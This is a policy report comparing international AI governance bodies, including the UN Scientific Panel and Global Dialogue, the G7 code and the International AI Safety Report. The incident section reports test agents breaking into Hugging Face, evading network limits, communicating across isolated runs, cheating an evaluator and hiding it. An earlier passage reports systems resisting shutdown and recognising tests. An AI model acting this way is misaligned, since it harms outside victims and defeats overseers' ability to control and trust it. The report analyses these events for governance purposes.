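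Neither resolution created an institution. In the Global Digital Compact, which is attached to the broader Pact for the Future, the members decided to establish a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI governance. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) recounts that these were two of the UN Advisory Body's seven recommendations. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations over the details, which the article calls an "arduous process".

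| Date | Step | How the Assembly decided |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Without a vote |
| 1 July 2024 | China-led resolution on building AI capacity | Without a vote |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Without a vote, after rejecting a late Russian amendment to the Pact |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution setting up the UN Scientific Panel and UN Global Dialogue | Without a vote |
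| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |

The negotiators of the 2025 resolution disagreed most about how close governments should be to the panel's scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies and from the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and money. The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left them out of the resolution.

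They also tightened the exclusion of military AI. The UN General Assembly's draft of June 2025 limited only the resolution itself to non-military AI. By July, the next draft had extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept that wording. Under the June draft, the panel could perhaps have argued that it could study AI weapons in its own reports. Under the final text, it can assess an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers, but not one that an army uses to do the same.

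The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the final terms for the panel and the dialogue. The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they think them necessary, and summarise existing research without prescribing policy. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Both depend on the UN's existing resources and on voluntary contributions, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact in its 2027–28 session.

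The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 without demanding a vote. It could have demanded one, since it did so at the same meeting for a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the UN's record. Six months later it demanded a vote on the list of panel members. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the list.

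Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. Another 72 members did not vote, so the 117 in favour were about three-fifths of the membership. That is still far more countries than belong to any of the smaller forums, but the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, had formally rejected both bodies before either had started work.

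### Two reports on the science

The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley, had already appeared in two full editions when the UN Scientific Panel first met in March 2026. Both projects summarise research for governments, and Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in each.

| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General | Britain commissioned the chair; governments and international organisations nominate advisers |
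| Experts | 40, of 37 nationalities | More than 100 contributors |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Published so far | Preliminary report, July 2026; brief on AI agents, September 2026 | Interim report, May 2024; full reports, January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Main audience | The UN Global Dialogue | The AI summits |
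| Who controls the text | The panel's members | The chair and the experts |

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs on 3 March. Seven members come from countries that had joined none of the smaller initiatives the Advisory Body counted: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Uganda.

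Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the Safety Report's advisory panel, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). That panel advises the chair, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, and the experts decide what to write. So the UN has an adviser in the smaller project as well as a panel of its own. Like Bengio, the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran both sits on the UN panel and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

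The UN panel denies that it duplicates other work. In its FAQ, it calls itself the first global scientific body devoted to AI and contrasts its continuing assessments with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The first claim is fair, since every UN member had a say in the panel's creation. The second is weaker, because the Safety Report is also a continuing series, with an edition for each of three successive summits. The UK government says neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition, so scientific independence doesn't clearly distinguish the two projects either.

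Their subjects differ more. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers farming, education, jobs, culture and child safety as well as the behaviour of advanced models. It estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A health ministry in Uganda would find material there on using AI tools in local languages, which is well outside the Safety Report's main purpose.

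The two projects overlap on frontier risk. The UN panel reported that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and that leading systems were getting better at recognising when someone was testing them. It also warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and misuse of biotechnology. These are central subjects of the Safety Report, and the UN panel mostly takes an existing assessment of them to a larger group of governments.

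The duplication may be worthwhile. Drawing on experience with climate change, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. Twenty-nine countries can't establish one for the whole UN. The duplication is also fairly cheap, since neither project has to run its own experiments. But if Bengio helps to lead both, governments shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

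Several researchers at Umeå University in Sweden wanted the UN panel to move further from frontier risk. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel emphasised catastrophic risk over inequality and other harms from existing systems. They thought this mirrored the research interests of some prominent members, though they did not question those members' integrity. Dignum was not opposed to the idea of a panel, having served on the Advisory Body that proposed it.

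The researchers also found that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their donations, or published its members' declarations of interest. Oweke points out that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. These facts make it harder for the panel to claim that it is more independent than the Safety Report, though they don't show that anyone influenced the findings.

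The UN panel is much faster than the bodies that inspired it. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment. Nobody outside the AI panel approves its findings, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The faster pace gives outside experts less time to find mistakes, and Oweke notes that the shorter briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

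The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Swiss summit follows in June. If the Safety Report continues to appear before each summit, governments will receive two assessments of frontier risk within a few months.

### Three places to talk

In the first seven months of 2026, governments discussed AI at India's summit in New Delhi, at the G7 summit in Evian, France, and at the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva.

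| Meeting | Who could take part | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February | Governments India invited, companies and the public | A declaration that 91 countries and organisations eventually supported, with voluntary initiatives |
| G7 summit, Evian, 15–17 June | The G7 and the EU; guest countries and AI executives for some sessions | A leaders' statement on AI and a task for finance ministers |
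| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | Every UN member, with companies, academics and civil society | Two days of discussion, for the co-chairs to summarise |

The UN meeting had the widest membership but the smallest formal output. Guterres opened it by warning that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*. Governments, companies and academics were to discuss how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), but the Assembly gave them no power to regulate anything or adopt a joint position. The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, were responsible for the summary, which doesn't commit the other governments.

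That could change slightly in 2027. The co-chairs of the second dialogue must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. This agreement would be the first text on AI governance that governments negotiated through the dialogue, though the Assembly did not say it should be binding.

The Assembly also listed seven subjects for the dialogue, which include most of what the smaller forums discuss. One is the compatibility of different countries' approaches to AI governance, which the G7 took up in April 2023. Others are safe and trustworthy systems, human rights and open-source AI. The list gives more attention to gaps in skills and computing power than the G7 code does, and developing countries pressed hardest on these gaps when the Assembly adopted the resolution. China also asked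 the panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a working lunch with the leaders on the last day of the G7 summit in Evian, along with the heads of smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea were among the guests at some of the discussions.

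Access to American models had become an urgent subject the week before, when the US government, citing national security, barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to suspend both models for everyone. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. On the way to the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

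iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to AI. They also wanted financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks of frontier models. They gave finance ministers and central bank governors the job of examining what AI means for the financial sector, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). These subjects are narrower than the UN's, and they concern the G7 directly because one member controls access to models that the others rely on.

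The digital ministers had met in Paris on 29 May. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they planned talks with the OECD and a network of government bodies that test advanced AI, to make AI risk assessments easier to compare. They did not mention the UN Scientific Panel or the UN Global Dialogue, although both were about to present their first results. In December 2023, they had listed the UN as a place to promote their framework.

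The G7 and the UN divide the political work reasonably clearly, if only because they have different members and interests. The G7 deals with security, finance and access among allies, while the UN lets every government be heard. The UN Global Dialogue and the AI summits are much harder to tell apart. Both are large, open meetings on the benefits and risks of AI, and neither makes binding decisions.

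The overlap will be more obvious in 2027, when the second UN dialogue and the Swiss summit take place about a month apart. A small ministry might reasonably send someone to only one. The summits have an advantage with Washington, which supported the Delhi declaration in the same month that it voted against the UN panel. The UN meeting has the advantage that countries don't depend on the host for an invitation.

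The Security Council is a fourth place to discuss AI, and the Assembly's limit on military subjects doesn't apply to it. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Bengio and the heads of AI laboratories about the risk of losing control of AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. The UN Scientific Panel may not prescribe policy, so it could not have made that recommendation in a report.

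### A serious incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach is a good test of the international arrangements because it involved a leading developer, an outside victim and software that no person was directing step by step, and because several forums had already written about incidents.

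| Text | What it offered in a case like this | Did anyone have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | Secure testing; sharing information on incidents | No |
| OECD incident work | A public record and a common format for reports | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A report to the European Commission | Yes, if the model fell under the Act |
| UN resolution, 2025 | A scientific brief, if the panel chose to write one | No |
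| G7 ministers' statement, October 2026 | A plan to share information more closely | No; too late for this case |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Alerts about serious incidents | No; too late for this case |

#### What the G7 code and the OECD offered

Under the G7 code, OpenAI should have tested the agents in a secure environment (action 1) and told others what went wrong (action 4). OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of the breach, and the testing organisation METR investigated it. This is roughly the openness the G7 wanted, but it doesn't show that the code had any effect, because Hugging Face had its own reasons to disclose the breach, and a breach of another company's systems is hard to keep secret.

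The code would have been less useful if OpenAI had preferred not to disclose the breach. Action 4 sets no deadline, so no official could have said that a report was late, and a government that learned of the breach from a newspaper would have had no right to details.

The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from press coverage, and has published definitions and a common reporting format so that countries can describe incidents in the same way. If Japan and France each kept a register in that format, officials could see whether both had recorded the same kind of failure. But the OECD doesn't require companies to report incidents, and its monitor relies on journalists, so it can't record incidents until they become public.

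#### What the EU required

Of these forums, only the EU legally requires developers to report incidents. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. The EU's code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, for which signatories must submit a first report within five days. OpenAI signed the code in 2025.

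OpenAI may not have had to report this breach. The Act covers models on the EU market, and a developer may test an agent built on a model it hasn't released there. The Commission would also have to consider whether the damage to Hugging Face was serious enough to require a report. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the breach. Any report the Act required would go to European officials, who have no general obligation to pass it on to other governments.

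The EU's rules are still the most useful precedent, because they specify what counts as a serious incident, who must be told and how quickly, all of which the G7 left open. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites both the Commission's draft reporting template and the OECD's monitor in its preliminary report. But the two remain separate, so a company that completes the European form has not reported anything to the OECD.

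#### What the UN panel did

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded on 21 September with its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel reported that the agents had got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. The panel concluded that AI failures can cross national borders and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

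This is a strong argument for pooling reports, but the panel cannot collect them. It based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and other research. It had no power to question OpenAI's staff or demand records, so it would have had little to assess if the companies had published nothing.

The panel also reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures, and offered their methods as options for governments. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu said that such fields had learned from incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, but that these methods might not be enough for more capable agents. According to the press release, AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. That sounds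 like work for the Security Council, which could discuss the brief at its meeting on AI two days later.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, thought the panel had misread the case, which they saw as a company's familiar failure of security and oversight. They objected to language that seemed to blame the agents. In their view, existing corporate liability rules already gave governments enough reason to act, without a disputed theory about losing control of AI.

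The critics have a point about emphasis, but both explanations can be true, since a company can be responsible for a badly secured test and still have trained agents that ignore instructions. The panel itself wrote that the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also discussed liability, but warned that courts would find it hard to decide what had caused the harm and what counted as reasonable care. Under either explanation, other governments can't hold a company liable for a failure they never hear about.

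The UN Global Dialogue could not respond at all, because it met at the beginning of July and won't meet again until May 2027. The Advisory Body had suggested that governments might use the dialogue to share information about serious incidents, but the Assembly left incidents out of the dialogue's seven subjects. A government could still raise an incident as a lesson learned, but this might be up to a year after it happened.

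#### What the G7 and France added

According to 春夏冬, the chair's statement from the G7 digital ministers' meeting of 20 October named two sources of risk: misuse, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The chair said that G7 members needed to coordinate how they understood, identified and shared information about risks and incidents. The ministers also discussed safety measures to take before release, which matter here because the breach happened during testing.

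The G7 already has four groups that might deal with such a breach: one each for digital ministries, national cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities, and foreign ministries (the Ise-Shima Cyber Group). If an AI agent broke into a bank, all four might have reason to get involved, and each might assume that another had warned the bank's foreign partners. The ministers considered creating a high-level group to coordinate the four in a serious, fast-moving case, but did not set it up.

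The chair called the risks of frontier AI inherently global but stressed the G7's role in coordinating like-minded countries. Besides the Reporting framework, the statement recommended using the work of the OECD, the network of testing bodies and the international standards organisations. The list, as 春夏冬 reports it, did not include the UN Scientific Panel, although the panel had published an analysis of this kind of incident a month earlier.

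On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

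For OpenAI, the Paris Call is a somewhat clearer promise than action 4 of the G7 code because it specifically covers alerts about serious incidents. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company, OpenAI would be publicly committed to warning others. But the American government, which is best placed to investigate OpenAI, is not part of the arrangement, and a signatory that stayed silent would face no penalty.

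The texts on incidents therefore overlap somewhat. The G7, the OECD and the Paris Call's signatories all want companies to share information, the EU can require some of it, and the UN panel can explain an incident once the facts are public. But none of them runs a system that would reliably warn every affected country. If an American company's agent entered a hospital's computers in a country outside the EU, the G7 and the Paris Call, the hospital might learn what happened from the company or the press, but none of these texts would require the company to tell that country's government.

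## Should the UN lead, coordinate or stay out?

Guterres wants governments to close gaps like this one at the UN. On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the end of his term, he asked member states for a global framework for managing AI risks. Four days earlier, President Trump had told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The G7's ministers have preferred to write rules with their allies first. Many scholars expect a large number of forums to share the work, perhaps with the UN connecting them.

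### The case for UN leadership

Guterres made his call in Bridgetown, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados co-hosted. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), his framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, as well as help for countries that can't apply these alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The UN Advisory Body had proposed no oversight of developers in 2024, so this is a much bigger request, and his successor will have to pursue it.

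The argument for UN leadership starts with the fact that AI's risks cross borders. A model built in California can harm people in Barbados, whose parliament has no power over the laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that people can use and misuse AI across borders, so national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. Guterres concludes that everyone should help to write the rules, and that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it alone represents the whole world.

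At the summit, an interviewer asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She said yes to both, and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. A developer that disliked this condition could stop selling in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but it would find it much harder to leave every country that had agreed on the same condition.

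Guterres also warned early in 2026 that a patchwork of separate rules would "raise costs, weaken safety, and widen divides", as Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count* reports. He accepted that no single model for handling AI risk suits every country, but asked for comparable tests and common terms, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report from Bridgetown.

Guterres has come to describe a larger role for the UN. At Bletchley in 2023, he offered it as a universal "platform for coordination", according to Northeast Herald's *At UK's AI Summit, Antonio Guterres says risks outweigh rewards* (2023). In his speech launching the UN Global Dialogue in September 2025, he called the UN "the world's principal venue" for collective attention to AI, according to the UN's transcript.

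China also favours the UN, though its position is vague. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, which falls short of agreeing to inspections of Chinese laboratories.

Governments want to talk about AI at the UN. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about it during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. They agree much less about what the UN should do. Two days after the Bridgetown summit, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member, voted on a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions,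 after the United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had introduced the draft, according to Mills' *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026). Russia's sponsorship may have put off some European governments that support the UN's work on AI.

The vote is a bad sign for Guterres's plan, although it was not a reply to him. Only two-fifths of the UN's members voted for the draft, even though it was much less demanding than a framework with independent oversight.

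Supporters of the UN can answer that a text may start out weak and gain force later. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick suggest this in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compares a possible Assembly declaration on AI with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 1948 declaration was not binding but became the basis for later treaties. It also had broader support at the start, with eight countries abstaining and none voting against it.

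### The case for starting with smaller groups

The G7's digital ministers wrote in 2023 that their framework showed how quickly democracies could act. G7 countries are home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Cohere, so their governments can summon the people who build the models and change the laws those people work under. They also share enough political values to agree on more than generalities. Klein and Patrick doubt that G7 members could ever agree with China and Russia on ethical standards for AI used in surveillance and censorship, and expect that any text every UN member accepts will reflect the lowest common denominator.

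The G7 has a good precedent in the Financial Action Task Force, which it founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force writes standards, checks how well countries meet them and publicly lists those that fall short. Banks then tend to do less business with the listed countries. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted the standards. Klein and Patrick think the G7 could do something similar for AI, treating UN standards as a minimum, adding stricter ones and eventually trying to spread those to everyone. A G7 body might, for example, assess how well governments were carrying out the Hiroshima code, but the G7 has not created one.

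Countries outside the group can object that they would be joining a system whose rules others had already set. The G7's best reply is that waiting for 193 governments would leave everyone unprotected. Ho and colleagues partly agree. They think the states with the most advanced AI, or like-minded states with the right expertise, may have to deal with urgent risks first, but they warn that such groups may find it harder to enlist other countries afterwards.

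A small group can also disagree. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) reports that Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018 and that the United States vetoed it at the G7 the following year. The negotiations then moved to the OECD. The United States, whose government opposes international regulation of AI, will chair the G7 in 2027 and set the agenda of the group that wrote the Hiroshima code.

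### The case for many forums

The UN Advisory Body wanted the UN to be an "enabling connector" among other forums. Klein and Patrick expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. They argue that this arrangement suits AI because governments have several jobs to do and can choose different members for each. For instance, every country might join a discussion of AI in schools, while a few share information about a dangerous model. Governments can also start without a treaty.

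Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, agree, but describe the existing regime complex as weak. The G7 drew on the OECD's work in 2023, but most forums work separately. The paper favours strengthening the links between forums over creating another large institution, and suggests common targets, better information sharing and ways to settle conflicts. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also favours expanding the distributed system over consolidating it.

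Supporters of this approach disagree about who should make the connections. The Advisory Body proposed an office in the UN Secretariat. Roberts and colleagues wanted forums to align their work around goals developed by an expert body, ideally at the UN, but doubted that governments could create one. They suggested the OECD as a stopgap, preferably with a G20 mandate, because some states might ignore a mostly European organisation. Roberts and colleagues were too pessimistic about the UN, whose members created an expert panel the next year.

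The main weakness of this plan is that connecting two forums doesn't make them agree, and a UN office could describe governments' differences accurately without changing their policies. Every G20 member supports "fairness" in AI, for example, but Roberts and colleagues point out that the EU has understood this to require bans on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity in the name of social stability.

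Roberts and colleagues reply by pointing to climate policy. After governments failed to reach a strong global agreement in Copenhagen in 2009, cities, companies and groups of countries did more on their own, using the UN climate panel's reports as a common reference. The researchers admit that some participants in such a system will break their promises, and that countries compete more over AI than over climate. They still think incremental progress is more likely than a single global bargain.

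### The case against international governance

In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to manage its bad elements very carefully. He wants the American government to do this, partly through the Department of Justice.

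Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, put the case more positively at a meeting in Washington in June. He wanted governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. A country could achieve this by working with other free-market economies, without building every part of the technology itself, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration therefore welcomes some international cooperation but objects to international control.

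Competition with China is central to the American argument. Trump has repeatedly warned that global governance could hold the United States back. If American companies obeyed a UN rule and a rival quietly ignored it, the less careful side would gain an advantage. A defender of this view could add that voters can replace a government that regulates badly, but correcting a mistake in a global agreement might require the consent of 193 governments.

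But American models also affect people who can't vote in American elections. The administration could reply that Barbados is free to pass its own laws and set its own conditions of sale. That is a good answer for products sold in Barbados, but not for an agent that breaks into a Barbadian bank from abroad, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Guterres sees competition as a reason to cooperate. He told rival AI powers in September that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Ho and colleagues agree that the advantages of rapid development make governments less likely to regulate enough on their own. If each side is careless only because it fears the other, an agreement could help both. But each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, and no UN text on AI provides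 for that.

### How much slower is the UN?

The G7's leaders published their code just over five months after they asked for talks. The UN took 28 months from appointing its Advisory Body to the first meeting of its Scientific Panel. This comparison is unfair to the UN, because a voluntary text is much easier to produce than a new institution.

| Product | Counting from | Ready | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
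| UN Advisory Body's interim report | Its appointment, October 2023 | December 2023 | 2 months |
| G7 code | The leaders' mandate, May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 months |
| Interim International AI Safety Report | The Bletchley summit, November 2023 | May 2024 | 6 months |
| G7 Reporting framework | The leaders' mandate, May 2023 | February 2025 | 21 months |
| UN Scientific Panel's first meeting | The Advisory Body's appointment, October 2023 | March 2026 | 28 months |
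| UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report | The Advisory Body's appointment, October 2023 | July 2026 | 32 months |

The UN's experts wrote a text faster than the G7's governments did, but the experts didn't need anyone else's approval. The G7 took 21 months to produce something more lasting than a text, even though the OECD already had the staff.

The two scientific reports are the fairest pair to compare, since both summarise research for governments. Britain and its partners produced theirs in six months, while the UN took 32. The delay came mainly from governments, which spent 22 months on the steps that led to the resolution creating the UN panel. The panel then wrote its report within four months of first meeting. So the UN is slow mainly when its members have to agree on a new institution. Now that the panel exists, it can work about as quickly as a smaller forum's experts.

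Smaller groups are also slow when they want binding rules. The EU took more than three years to propose, negotiate and publish the AI Act, and the Council of Europe's treaty still isn't in force. Guterres wants a framework within a year. If it included real oversight, that would be very fast by either group's standards, so a declaration by that date is more plausible.

### Do countries adopt rules they did not write?

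States sometimes adopt standards set by bodies they don't fully belong to. Ho and colleagues note that many do so with the Financial Action Task Force's standards because they consider this to be in their interest. They do it partly for fear of losing access to banks, so their consent is fairly grudging. The G20 also endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, but these required very little of China and Russia, which are not OECD members.

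The Council of Europe's conventions are a less encouraging precedent, because rules written by a few countries can spread widely and still leave the world with two systems. According to Roberts and colleagues, some states that had no part in drafting the conventions have refused to ratify them and have pushed for a more representative process at the UN. Their example is the cybercrime convention of 2001. Many countries outside Europe eventually joined it, but Russia and others campaigned for an alternative, and the General Assembly adopted a separate cybercrime treaty in 2024.

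Something similar may be happening with AI. The Friends Group has 70 members, but most of the countries that were outside the earlier forums have not joined it. In 2024 Klein and Patrick warned that rival coalitions, such as the BRICS group or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, might copy the G7's method and write their own standards. Two years later China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization, which plans to work on standards.

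Helping to write a text doesn't guarantee that a country will use it, either. Every UNESCO member at the time adopted the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. The money-laundering standards had few authors but much more follow-up, because a country that ignored them could lose business.

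Governments could attach similar consequences to AI rules. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to advanced models or computing power conditional on participation, or refusing AI imports from countries that an international body has not certified. In a video for the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to allAfrica.

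Such conditions would probably increase compliance, but they would also give outsiders a stronger reason to demand a say. If Kenya could lose access to an American model by breaking a rule, Kenyan officials would reasonably ask who wrote it. Klein and Patrick add that strict Western conditions might lead countries to choose China as their supplier.

### What China's presence gained and cost

At Bletchley the governments gained China's signature on a statement that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, and its support for the scientific report. Inviting China had little downside, because Britain made the plan for testing models with a smaller group, so China couldn't weaken that plan or see what the group's members might later share. Klein and Patrick call the invitation prudent, because including a rival on some subjects makes it less likely to set up competing institutions. The invitation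 didn't prevent China from setting one up in 2026, although nobody can know whether China would have done so sooner if it had been excluded.

Other countries can't confine China to part of the discussion as easily at the UN, where it is a full member with a veto in the Security Council. China uses the UN to pursue its own disputes. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation, according to Roberts and colleagues. But China has also helped developing countries get training and computing power onto the UN's agenda.

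China's signature on an agreement is weak evidence of what it will do. China and Russia both accepted UNESCO's recommendation, which opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance, but Klein and Patrick point out that the commitment was voluntary and unenforceable. Western governments also break voluntary promises, but their courts, journalists and opposition parties make it easier to discover when they do.

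In February 2026 the United States objected that the new bodies exceeded the UN's mandate. That objection would apply whoever sat on the panel, so China's presence doesn't explain American opposition to the UN process either.

For the most dangerous systems, some agreement that includes China seems unavoidable, since China and the United States have most of the world's leading AI supercomputing power. It need not be made at the UN. Roberts and colleagues suggest that China, the EU and the United States might be able to deal with the key risks by themselves, though they see little consensus among the three on what to do. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders took these positions on the same day.

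### One central body or many?

Cihon and colleagues looked at the history of trade, environmental and other agreements for lessons about AI. They found good arguments on both sides.

A central body has advantages in **power and cost**. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. Where no central body existed, agreements sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost thirty years to agree to phase them down. A single body also saves money and travel, which matters most to small ministries.

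**Slowness and brittleness** count against a central institution, and they are a serious concern for a technology that changes every few months. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in three years, then took another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26 percent tariff cut in eight months. The round of tariff talks that began in 1986 took 125 countries 91 months, although they agreed on a deeper cut of 38 percent. Once a central institution exists, it may not adapt when the problem changes. If it fails publicly, governments may be reluctant to try again, and if it merely does little, it can still get in the way of something better.

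A central body also has to choose between strict commitments and wide membership, because fewer countries will join if the terms are strict. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later left anyway, so the other countries had accepted a weaker agreement without keeping the member it was meant to accommodate. Guterres faces the same choice, because the United States is the most important participant in any AI framework but also the least willing to take part.

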